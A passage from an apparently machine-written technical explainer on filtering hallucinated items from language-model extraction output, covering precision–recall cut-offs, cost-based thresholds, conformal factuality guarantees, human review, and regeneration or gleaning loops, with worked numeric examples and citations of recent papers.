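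Suppose a document contains eight true items and the generator returns ten items, six of them true. The table ranks the ten by score. Each row shows the result of keeping its item and every item above it.

| Rank | Score | Item is | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | true | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.95 | true | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | hallucinated | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
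| 4 | 0.86 | true | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | true | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.71 | hallucinated | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.62 | true | 0.71 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.50 | hallucinated | 0.63 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.41 | true | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | hallucinated | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Plotting precision against recall for these rows gives a *precision–recall curve*. As the cut-off gets lower, recall never falls, but precision rises at some steps and falls at others. The curve ends at a recall of 0.75 because the generator missed two items.

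A yes-or-no grader gives only one point on such a chart. Numeric scores also seem to work better. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several language models grade the claims in short biographies, and numeric scores consistently worked better than yes-or-no answers. Combining several responses per claim also helped, but asking the model to reason step by step or highlight its evidence did not reliably help.

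### Choosing a point from the costs

Let c_F be the cost of keeping a hallucinated item and c_M the cost of dropping a true one. If an item has probability p of being true, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_F and dropping it has an expected cost of p × c_M. Keeping it is cheaper when

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If keeping a wrong item is as bad as dropping a correct one, the cut-off is a 50% probability that the item is correct. If a false alarm at Tencent wastes 15 minutes of a developer's time and a missed bug wastes an eight-hour working day, the cut-off is 15 / (15 + 480), or about 3%. Unlike the cut-off that maximizes F1, this one does not depend on the other items in the list.

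The formula needs calibrated probabilities, which many graders don't supply. A safer method is to label a sample of items, add up the weighted errors at every possible cut-off, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total. In the ten-item list, if a hallucinated item counts three times as much as a missed one, keeping only the top two items gives the lowest total. If a missed item counts three times as much, keeping the top nine does. In the first case, the formula gives a cut-off of 0.75, which keeps five items, including the hallucinated item with a score of 0.90. In the second, it gives 0.25, which also keeps nine items. Ten items are far too few to choose a cut-off in practice, because one hallucinated item with a high score can change the result this much.

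### Recall at a fixed precision

Users often can't quantify the harm of an error but know how many errors they can tolerate. *Recall at precision x*, or R@Px, is the highest recall at any cut-off where precision is at least x%. In the ten-item list, R@P90 is 0.25, R@P80 is 0.50 and R@P70 is 0.625. Finding R@P80 means checking every row, because precision drops below 0.80 at the third item but later recovers. A search that stopped at the third item would report a recall of only 0.25.

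Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Recall Them All*, used this measure for L3X, a system that extracts long lists from long texts. Their 2025 paper on the same task, which has the same main title, covers eleven books and book series with about 16,000 pages. A typical task is to list all the enemies of Michael Corleone in the *Godfather* novels, of whom fan sites list 40.

L3X first collects as many names as it can. A search program retrieves about 500 short passages for each question, and a language model extracts names from a few passages at a time. The system repeats this with five differently worded prompts and pools the results. It also identifies which passages produced the most names and processes similar ones first. With Llama 3.1 70B, this stage reached about 84% recall and about 14% precision. If those averages held for Corleone's enemies, the list would contain about 33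 true names and 210 false ones.

The system then ranks the names. For each batch of passages i, the model returns a list Lᵢ and a probability for that list as a whole. The score of a name is the sum of those probabilities over every batch whose list includes it:

score(name) = Σ P(Lᵢ), for all Lᵢ that contain the name.

A name that turns up in many batches ranks high, while a minor character who appears once in a long series is likely to rank low, even if the relation is real. Because the scores are very uneven, L3X sets its cut-off at a quantile of the cumulative score distribution, 0.8 by default, rather than at a fixed score.

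Ranking gave a recall at 50% precision (R@P50) of 48.5%, equivalent to finding about 19 of Corleone's enemies along with as many false names. In the 2024 paper, Singhania and colleagues also had the model check each name with a yes-or-no question. This raised precision to 46.6%, but R@P50 was only 31.7%, or about 13 enemies, because the model rejected too many valid names. A user can still find a low-ranked name by looking further down the list, but a rejected name is lost at every cut-off.

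The 2025 results are similar. Ordinary retrieval without reordering the passages had a recall of 40.2% at 50% precision (R@P50), and the best version came close to 50%. At 80% precision, the best recall was around 36%. For Corleone, raising the required precision from 50% to 80% would remove roughly 16 false names and 6 true ones. Singhania and colleagues also tested a classifier that rechecks low-scoring names. It searches the whole book for passages about each name and keeps the name if they resemble the passages behind the top-ranked names. They report that this also helped. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably reject fewer valid names.

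A model can get high recall without over-generating. In Jafari and colleagues' test on general-knowledge prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and had a recall of 44.4% at a precision of 28.6%. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per reference fact and had almost the same recall, 42.6%, at a precision of 38.6%.

R@P uses the best cut-off in hindsight, because finding that cut-off requires a gold list. For a new document, the cut-off has to come from earlier labelled examples, and precision may fall short of the target.

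### A cut-off with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to use labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate on new outputs within a preset limit. Their method, *conformal factuality*, adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

1. A model splits each output into separate claims and gives each one a score.
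2. People label every claim in n example outputs as true or false.
3. For each example, a program finds the *safe cut-off*, the lowest value above which every claim is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. The program sorts the n safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. For new outputs, the filter keeps only the claims that score above this value.

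The method guarantees that, after filtering, a new output has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no false claims. The proof assumes that the examples and the new output are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new output's unknown safe cut-off is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th value is k / (n + 1), and step 4 picks the smallest k that makes this at least 1 − α.

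In the ten-item list, the highest-scoring hallucinated item has a score of 0.90, so that is the safe cut-off. Suppose eight other labelled lists have safe cut-offs of 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.77, 0.84 and 0.96. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so step 4 selects the eighth-smallest cut-off, 0.90. This keeps two of the six true items in the ten-item list. With α = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.96, which keeps only one. With α = 0.05, step 4 requires a tenth value, but there are only nine, so the only safe policy is to return nothing. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled examples.

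The method is this strict because the guarantee covers the whole output. If each of 20 kept items independently had a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be 82%. A user who can tolerate a few errors in a long list would therefore lose many true items for a guarantee they don't need. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that guarantees only that a chosen share of the kept claims is true, but they found that it kept few more claims in practice.

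The test of the main method used GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Of the practical ways to score a claim, the best was to count how many times it reappeared in five further samples.

| Dataset | Outputs with no false claim, before filtering | Gain from filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | to about 80% | about half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | about 75% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
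| Maths problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 15 points | about a tenth |

The removed claims include both true and false ones, so t can't be calculated from these shares. The shares do show that how many claims must be removed to meet a guarantee depends on how well the score separates true claims from false ones and on how many errors there were to begin with.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The share of error-free outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. A team that labels 25 examples and aims for 80% error-free outputs could easily end up with 70%. Labelling more examples would reduce this spread.

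The guarantee is also an average over subjects. A filter that leaves 95% of outputs about famous people free of errors, but only 50% of those about obscure people, meets an 80% target if two thirds of the requests are about famous people. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets the cut-off so that the guarantee holds within each group. An earlier method by Cherian and colleagues, summarised in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), also extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts. Neither kind of guarantee determines how many claims the filter keeps.

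The guarantee depends on the labels as much as on the scores. People labelled the claims in the original experiments, but the mathematics works for any labeller. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if a factuality score, for example from an entailment model, passes a fixed threshold. A guarantee based on such labels is only as reliable as that model, and a lenient threshold weakens the guarantee without changing the stated percentage.

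### Where the guarantee breaks down

Chen and colleagues tested conformal filtering on biographies, maths problems and search questions, with reference text in the prompt. To see whether the examples used to set the cut-off must match the material being filtered, they set it once with claims written by GPT-4 and once with claims from the model that wrote the test outputs. With the GPT-4 claims, the share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in maths. Some entailment scorers still met the target with one generator, but they kept few true claims and behaved differently with other generators. Anyone who changes the generator should therefore label new examples and set the cut-off again.

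In a second test, they replaced some of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones. The share of error-free outputs dropped sharply as the share of planted errors rose from 10% to 50%. Planting errors among the calibration examples as well restored the target rate when there were enough of them, but far more outputs were then empty. The scores apparently did not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so meeting the target required deleting nearly everything.

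The usual measure counts empty outputs as error-free, and the competition that Clay and colleagues entered rewarded empty answers in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of outputs that are not empty, and what share of those are error-free. At high targets, every scorer they tried kept only a small share of the true claims.

A scorer's size was a poor guide to its performance. A small DeBERTa entailment model matched or beat the language models at scoring biographies, and within the Qwen3 family the 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well as the 32-billion one. Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than the language models, but their own estimates for a text of fixed length imply about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. Scoring each claim five times with the language model, as in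 some of their tests, would bring both figures above 100.

Other researchers have looked for ways to delete less:

- *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with claims that depend on each other. In a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can leave the next without support, so the method requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. A list of entities and relations has a similar problem if the filter drops an entity but keeps its relations.
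- *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. A system that is unsure of "17 January 2012" could return "2012". This is especially useful when the answer is a single fact, because deleting that fact leaves nothing.
- *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes the generation step. It draws from the outputs whose claims score well, and uses labelled data to set the threshold. It stayed close to the target error rate, and its outputs were considerably more useful than those of a filter applied afterwards, mainly where claims depended on each other.

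### Deleting, flagging and sending to a person

A system can also do something other than keep or drop an item. It can keep the item with a warning, or send it to a person. The same cost calculation shows when review is worthwhile. If a review costs c_R and the reviewer is always right, then review is the cheapest option when

c_R / c_M < p < 1 − c_R / c_F.

This gives two cut-offs. The system keeps items above the upper one, drops items below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. Suppose each error of either kind adds 4 to the total loss and each review adds 1. The cut-offs are then 0.25 and 0.75. Four of the ten items in the earlier list go to a reviewer, who confirms two and rejects two. The final list has six true items and one hallucinated one, so its precision is 0.86 and its recall is 0.75. The total loss is 8, from four reviews and one error. The best single cut-off leaves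 three errors, for a loss of 12.

If wrongly keeping an item and wrongly dropping one cost the same, no item is worth reviewing once review costs more than half as much as an error. Review takes roughly 14 seconds for each of Barrow and colleagues' quoted legal passages, but about 15 minutes for a Tencent bug alert. Supplying a quotation with each item may therefore improve recall more than a better score would, because quicker review is worthwhile for more items.

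Flagging keeps the list's recall intact and needs no reviewer, but it leaves the decision to the reader. Readers who ignore the flags are using the unfiltered list, and those who skip every flagged item lose as much recall as if the items had been deleted. Flagging suits lists that people will read with the source at hand, such as the security alerts for which Xiong and Zhang recommended advice over automatic suppression. It works poorly when another program uses the list, unless that program handles flagged items separately.

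Deletion is the natural choice when nobody will review the items later and wrong items do more harm than missing ones. Even then, it makes sense to store the deleted items with their scores, so that the user can lower the cut-off without running the generator again.

### When losing true items is cheap

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a filter that can reasonably drop many items. The paper uses language models to build test questions for search systems from financial reports, laws and patents. One model extracts single facts from the documents and another combines them into questions. A filter removes facts that are incomplete, trivial or not really facts. A second filter checks each question on five criteria, including whether it gives away its own answer, and discards any question that fails one.

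Eight researchers checked 480 of the filters' decisions.

| Stage | Sound items | Sound items discarded | Flawed items | Flawed items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 163 | 51 (31%) | 77 | 8 (10%) |
| Questions | 167 | 59 (35%) | 73 | 12 (16%) |

Cho and Lee accept this loss because a flawed question would distort the evaluation, while a missing one does little harm. Their financial documents alone contain 3,281 passages, and the benchmark needs only 645 questions from them, so the generator can easily supply replacements. The loss could still matter if the filter tended to reject a particular kind of question. If it rejected the hardest ones, for example, the benchmark would be easier than intended.

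The percentages in the table do not apply to the whole collection, because half of the sampled items had passed the filter and half had failed. Of the facts that passed, 112 of 120 were sound (93%), as were 51 of the 120 that failed (42.5%). If q is the share of all facts that the filter passes, then

t = 0.933q / (0.933q + 0.425(1 − q)).

At q = 0.5, this gives the 0.69 in the sample. If the filter passes 80% of the facts, t is about 0.90; if it passes 20%, t is about 0.35. Cho and Lee describe the 20 flawed items that passed the filters as 4.2% of the sample. They are 8.3% of the 240 items that the filters kept, which is the more relevant figure for someone using the output.

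RARE also avoids score cut-offs when it chooses among the remaining facts, because language models' confidence scores are poorly calibrated and hard to compare across criteria. It ranks the facts separately on each criterion and adds up the reciprocals of the ranks. A fact that comes first, second and fourth on three criteria gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. It then keeps a fixed number of facts from each passage. Keeping a fixed number works when the user knows how many items are needed, but it does not suit extracting everything a document contains, because a document with many true items would lose more of them.

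### When some items matter more than others

Ordinary recall treats every true item as equally valuable. Jafari and colleagues propose a weighted version. A language model rates each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of the fact is

w = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. (This α has nothing to do with the error rate above.) Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the output covers, divided by the total weight of all the reference facts.

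Suppose two of a document's eight true items are important and have a weight of 1 each, and the other six have a weight of 0.25 each, for a total weight of 3.5. A filter that keeps four true items has an ordinary recall of 0.50. Its weighted recall is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71 if the four include both important items, and 1 / 3.5 = 0.29 if they include neither.

The same weights can set a separate cut-off for each item if w × c_M replaces c_M in the cost formula. When c_F = c_M, an item with a weight of 1 must have a probability above 0.5 to be kept, and one with a weight of 0.25 must have a probability above 0.8. A medical records system could then keep a doubtful drug allergy but drop an equally doubtful note about diet.

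Jafari and colleagues found that models generally cover the most important facts better than the full set, so plain recall somewhat overstates the practical harm of what a generator leaves out. A filter may likewise delete less important facts more often, since a score based on repeated mentions favours prominent items. Those deletions still matter to a user looking for rare side effects or minor characters. A language model assigns the weights, and a fact it rates 1 on both scales gets a weight of zero.

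### The running cost of a judge

Grading also takes time and computation, which can be a reason not to use a judge. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) presents a system that reads papers about digital twins (software copies of physical systems, kept up to date with live data) and fills in 21 descriptive fields. In one version, a second model scores each field from 1 to 5 and sends those below 4 back for another attempt, up to twice. Fiter and colleagues ran it with six open-weight models on five papers, 25 times each.

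The judge raised accuracy by an average of 2.11% in relative terms, from about 85% to 87% of fields. Average run time rose from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. The extraction step took ten times as long, 647.9 seconds instead of 62.5, but most of the original run time went on a later step that the judge doesn't affect. The judge added about two correct fields for every five papers, and each extra field took roughly 26 minutes of additional processing. The runs were done in parallel on a hosted service, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute times.

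The judge's effect varied widely around the average. On one paper, it raised the accuracy of Ministral 3 8B from 85.7% to 94.7%, but on another it left the scores of the two largest models unchanged. Accuracy here measures only whether the system was right to fill a field or leave it blank, so it would not reflect any improvement in the text itself.

Fiter and colleagues advise using the judge only if time and budget allow, and not where speed matters. Much of the added time and expense arises because their judge has 358 billion parameters, about three times as many as the largest extraction model, and because every low score can trigger a new extraction and another round of judging. A filter that grades each item once and drops the failures avoids the repeated rounds, and a small entailment model would make grading faster and cheaper still. In a loop like DTScribe's, raising the cut-off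 from 4 to 5 would also increase the running time, because it would send back more fields, including many that were already correct.

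## Can generating again bring back missing items?

A true item can go missing in two ways. The generator may never return it, or the generator may return it and the grader may reject it. If the generator has recall R and the grader has true-accept rate t, the share of true items missing from the final list is

1 − Rt = (1 − R) + R(1 − t).

The first term covers items the generator never returned, and the second covers items the grader rejected. In the 100-item document, with R = 0.60 and t = 0.9, the generator leaves out 40 true items and the grader rejects 6. Generating again is the only way to recover any of the 40.

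### How many items the generator leaves out

On ListQA, the benchmark of list questions answered from memory, the best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, left out just over 40% of the reference entries. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 60%. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran counted an entry as included if its text appeared anywhere in the model's answer, regardless of format. This method misses aliases, so it somewhat understates recall. Newer models probably also do better.

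For one question, the model had to list which of Dua Lipa's works were nominated for MTV's choreography award between 2017 and 2024. It listed two of the four and no incorrect ones, so its precision was perfect and its recall was 0.50. A filter would have had nothing to remove.

Most items are missing because the model does not know them. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page behind each question, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B's rose from 16.0% to 80.5%. Letting Claude reason at length before answering raised its recall only from 40.2% to 43.2%. Generating again from memory can recover only facts that the model knows but left out. Some lists were also too short. The prompt said that every answer has three to ten entries, but GPT-5.4 mini returned fewer than three for 14% of the questions and Gemma 4 31B for 29%.

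Models also leave out items that are in the prompt. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, biomedical questions and search results from a database. The search results contained 237 correct answers, and the model returned 136 of them (57%). A typical prompt had about 15,000 tokens and mentioned 538 entities.

The model returned 85.5% of the answers in the first tenth of the prompt, 26% of those between 30% and 40% of the way through, and only 1 of the 13 in the last three tenths. Chen and colleagues attribute this to weaker attention to later text. But the search program put the most relevant documents first, so the later answers were probably also less obvious. A wider search, which supplied more text, raised the share of correct answers in the prompt from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share that the model returned stayed at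 about 48%.

The wording of the question can also limit the list. One user described swollen gums and asked which disease could be the cause. The prompt contained 18 of the 21 diseases on the gold list, but the model returned only 4, mostly well-known ones such as gingivitis. That is a sensible reply to a patient, but it misses most of the diseases to be extracted. Another question asked for "an investigational" drug of a certain class for high blood pressure, and the model named 1 of the 14 in its prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the singular wording. The model may also have left out some drugs because they were not investigational, since two of the missing drugs, doxazosin and terazosin, have long had approval. In both cases, asking for every match would be a better first step than asking the same question twice, because it would take less computation.

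In some extraction tasks, the first pass misses almost nothing. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) compares a single pass with more elaborate pipelines for extracting materials data from research papers. In one test, the single pass had a recall of 0.993, and the best pipeline reached 0.998. It makes sense to measure the generator's recall on a few documents before building a loop that generates again.

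### What more rounds can recover in theory

Suppose that 50 of the document's 100 true items are easy and 50 are hard. Each round finds any given easy item with probability 0.9 and any given hard item with probability 0.3, independently of the other rounds. An item with probability p is still missing after n rounds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected recall is

0.5 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

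| Rounds | Easy items found | Hard items found | Recall before grading | Recall after grading (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 25.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 38.0 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

After the second round, nearly all the new items are hard ones. If every item had the same 60% chance per round, recall before grading would reach 0.84 after two rounds and 0.97 after four. A forecast based only on the generator's average recall is therefore too high whenever some items are harder than others.

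Making the hard items easier to find can save several rounds. If a better prompt raised the probability of finding each one in a given round from 0.3 to 0.5, two rounds would give a recall of 0.87, about the same as four rounds with the old prompt.

If the grader reaches the same decision every time it sees an item, the last column of the table can never exceed 0.90. A grader with t = 0.9 accepts 90 of the 100 true items and rejects the other 10, however often the generator returns them. Recall approaches t as the rounds continue but cannot exceed it.

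The t in this limit is an average over all the document's true items. A test on the first round's output measures t mainly on easy items, which could make the limit look too high. Suppose the grader keeps 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, perhaps because both passes do poorly on the same awkward sentences. Then t is 0.89 for the first round's 45 easy and 15 hard items, but the actual limit is 0.825, the average over the whole document.

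Many graders give different verdicts on the same item from run to run. A system could regrade an item each time it reappears and keep it after a single approval. This would remove the limit on recall, but it would also give hallucinated items repeated chances to be approved.

### Running the same extraction several times

The simplest way to generate again is to run the same prompt several times, without showing the model its earlier lists, and keep every distinct item that any run returns. The model needs to choose its words with some randomness, or the lists will be nearly identical.

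LangExtract, an open-source library from Google, includes this method. Goel and Kiraly (2025) write in *Introducing LangExtract* that recall can fall when a model has to find many facts in a very long input. The library therefore splits documents into chunks, processes the chunks in parallel and can make several passes over them. It also records the exact position of each extracted item in the source text, which helps with merging because two items from the same stretch are probably the same. Goel and Kiraly do not report how much recall the extra passes add.

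Without positions, the program has to merge items by name. If it treats "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage" as different people, a second run seems to have found someone new. If it merges too freely, it can combine two real people into one and lose a true item.

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, measured how many more known errors a second pass finds. The test used 30 computer programs, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the errors it found in each one. One pass found 52.9% of the errors, and two independent passes together found 62.0%.

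That is a much smaller gain than independent chances would give. If every error had the same 52.9% chance of being found in each pass, two passes would have found 78%. The second pass found only about 18% of the errors the first had missed (0.43 of roughly 2.3 per document), whereas the second round in the easy/hard example finds 37.5% of the missing items (15 of 40). Song's errors seem to divide more sharply into those the model finds and those it doesn't.

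The same results also fit an extreme case in which the model has an 84% chance per pass of finding each of 64% of the errors, and no chance of finding the rest. Two passes would again reach 62% recall, but further passes would add almost nothing, because recall could never exceed 64%. Two passes are too few to tell whether this happened. Song also ran the two-pass version only once per document, compared with three times for the single pass, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

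Much of the second pass's output was repetition. Of the 18.4 findings per document in the combined lists, 5.6 described an error already covered by another finding. The combined lists also gained far more false findings than true ones.

### Asking only for what is missing

A system can avoid some of this repetition by showing the model its list and asking for additions. This method is called *gleaning*, a term from GraphRAG. GraphRAG is a Microsoft system that builds a graph of entities and relationships so that a model can answer questions about a whole collection of documents. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as follows.

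1. The model extracts entities and relationships from one chunk of text.
2. It receives its own list and must answer yes or no to whether it extracted every entity. The program forces a one-word answer by changing the probabilities of the next token.
3. If the model reports omissions, the next prompt tells it that "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction" and asks it to add them.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model reports that nothing is missing or the loop reaches a set maximum.

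Step 2 is harder than grading an item because the model has to detect what is missing from its list. If it wrongly reports that the list is complete, the loop ends early. Step 3 can instead overstate how much is missing, because its prompt refers to many missing entities even if there is only one.

Edge and colleagues report that gleaning let them use larger chunks without losing quality. But their evidence is a count of entity references, and without a gold list, a count can't distinguish recovered items from invented ones.

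The same problem affects *post-graph-rag*, an open-source system that stores this kind of graph in an ordinary database. For gleaning, the system makes one extra call per chunk, with a prompt that includes the entities and relations already found and requests only what the first pass missed (Rajah, 2026). The results below are from 40 chunks of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator.

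| | One pass | One pass + gleaning and alias merging |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 403 | 447 |
| Relations | 321 | 450 |
| Different relation labels | 227 | 341 |
| Duplicate relations | 7 | 0 |

Rajah describes the 40% increase in relations as a gain in recall, but nobody compared the relations with a gold list. Some of the 129 extra relations could be false, and others could restate a known fact under a new label, since the number of different labels rose by 114.

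The second version added alias merging as well as gleaning, so "Babbage" and "Mr. Babbage" became one entity. Merging should lower the number of entities, which suggests that gleaning added more than the 44 in the table. The effect of merging on relations is harder to predict. The second version also covered only 39 of the 40 chunks, because the system skipped one after its gleaning pass returned nothing usable. Elsewhere, Rajah describes a safer rule that keeps the first pass's results if gleaning fails, so a failed attempt to recover missing items doesn't discard everything already found in the chunk.

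Changing the generator had a larger effect than adding a pass. With the same text and settings, including one gleaning pass, Llama 3.3 70B produced 449 relations and MiniMax-M2.7 produced 705, an increase of 57%. These counts also don't measure how many of the relations are true, but if many of the extra ones are, a second round with a different model could recover items that the first model would keep missing.

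Song's experiment allows a rough comparison between gleaning and independent runs. In one version, the second reviewer was given the first reviewer's questions about the document, with answers from another session of the model, and looked for new errors. The two passes together found 60.7% of the errors and produced 3.7 repeated findings per document, compared with 62.0% and 5.6 for independent passes. Showing the second reviewer earlier work seems to have reduced repetition without increasing the share of errors found, although the reviewer saw a discussion of the document rather than a plain list of findings.

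### Changing the text or the prompt

Another round is more useful if it changes which items are hard to find. One way to do this is to give the model less text at a time. In a test by Edge and colleagues, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token chunks. Part of that increase may be repetition, because an entity that appears throughout a 2,400-token passage can count once in one large chunk but four times in four small ones. The result is still consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the model overlooked most of the answers in the later parts of a long prompt.

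Smaller chunks need more calls, each with its own copy of the instructions. But each call processes new text, whereas gleaning rereads the same chunk. The main risk is that a chunk boundary can split a relation in two or separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Rajah's system reduces this risk by overlapping the chunks. It also gives the model the document's title and the names found so far, so that a phrase such as "his father" can be linked to a name.

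A second way is to vary the questions. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a system that asks several different questions about the same document and merges answers that refer to the same thing. Each entity's confidence then depends on how many of the questions support it. L3X, the book-reading system, scores names in a similar way. A strict cut-off on such a score can defeat the purpose of the extra questions, because items found by only one question get the lowest confidence, and a single prompt would probably have missed them.

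A prompt can also name the kinds of item that the generator tends to miss. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, had language models remove identifying details from 100 notes written at a children's hospital in Texas, in which annotators had marked 5,322 such details. With a prompt based on the 18 categories in US privacy rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of them. Sixty-one of these were local identifiers, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. The prompt had not told the model to treat these as identifying.

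Adding four categories of local identifier to the prompt cut those 61 misses to 13. Overall recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975, while precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 0.829 and lowered recall to 0.969. The loss of precision comes partly from gaps in the gold list. The models had removed 414 details that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of these judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers.

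Palacios and colleagues also had the model recheck its own output for local identifiers. None of their multi-pass designs, including this one, had a higher F1 than a single well-written prompt. If the generator misses items because the prompt doesn't say they count, explaining what counts is a more direct remedy than another pass.

The gain could be smaller on other notes, because the researchers identified the missing categories from errors in the same notes they used for the test. The longer prompt also lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 0.141. It may be safer to use the targeted prompt as a second round and combine its items with those from the first, so that a bad second prompt can't remove anything already found, though it could still add false items.

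A new prompt cannot help if an earlier step has removed the right answer from the options. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes a second pass that may add missing observations to a list taken from a clinical transcript. In some versions, both passes receive the same shortened list of permitted concepts, so neither can return an observation whose concept was left out. The second pass should therefore use the full list of concepts, even if the first pass uses the shorter one to save tokens.

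### Recovering items that the grader rejected

Some systems send a rejected item back to the generator for another attempt. Clay and colleagues used this method in the competition where Qwen3 8B had to complete facts from memory. A judge assessed each answer, and if an answer failed, the model tried again, up to three times. The researchers compared three retry prompts on 100 questions.

| What the prompt contained | Precision | Recall | F1 |
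|---|---|---|---|
| Required format only | 0.078 | 0.325 | 0.126 |
| Format and correct examples from other questions | 0.097 | 0.338 | 0.151 |
| Format and the model's failed attempts | 0.103 | 0.338 | 0.158 |

Showing the model its failed attempts raised recall by 0.013, which is about the same as answering one more of the 100 questions in full. Correct examples raised it by the same amount, so the failed attempts may have done little more than show the model what an answer looks like. In a separate test, the researchers had the model write some facts about the subject before trying again. Recall rose from 0.320 to 0.340, but precision fell from 0.096 to 0.085. All these gains are too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

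A more basic problem with regenerating after a rejection is that some rejected items are true. In the 100-item document, the grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 rejects 20 items, 6 of which are true. A prompt that presents all 20 as mistakes misleads the model about those 6 and encourages it to replace them. Regeneration suits questions with a single answer, where a wrong answer means the right one is missing. In a long list, a rejected item usually gives little information about which other items are missing.

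Wrongly rejected items need a second check, preferably with better evidence. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, generating the rejected relations again would have returned them to the same panel with the same short quotations. About a third of the correct relations that the panel rejected had passed an earlier check against the whole web page, so regrading against the whole page could have recovered up to about a third of them.

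Suppose a second check with more context restores half of the true items that the first grader rejected, but also a tenth of the hallucinated ones. Then t rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and f from 0.30 to 0.37. The limit on recall also rises to 0.95, because the second check changes verdicts that would otherwise be final.

Whether to regenerate or regrade first depends on where the missing items are. After one round of the easy/hard example, the grader has rejected 6 true items, and regrading would recover 3 of them. Generating a second round is clearly better, because it would add 13.5 true items after grading. After four rounds, the rejected items include about 8.8 true ones. Regrading would recover 4.4 of these, while a fifth round would add only 3.2. Regrading would probably also take less computation by then, because it processes only the rejected items instead of the whole document.

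## Do hallucinations return when the loop is repeated?

A document contains a fixed number of true items, so each round has fewer left to find, but false items have no such limit. A page that names 20 people allows 380 ordered pairs, and a model can attach many different relations to each pair. If every round produces new hallucinated items and the grader keeps a constant share of them, errors keep accumulating after nearly all the true items have been found.

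In the easy/hard example, suppose each round returns 20 hallucinated items that no earlier round returned. A grader with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 lets six of them through each round.

| Rounds | True items kept | Hallucinated items kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
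| 3 | 74.5 | 18 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.780 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 82.4 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.776 | 0.628 |

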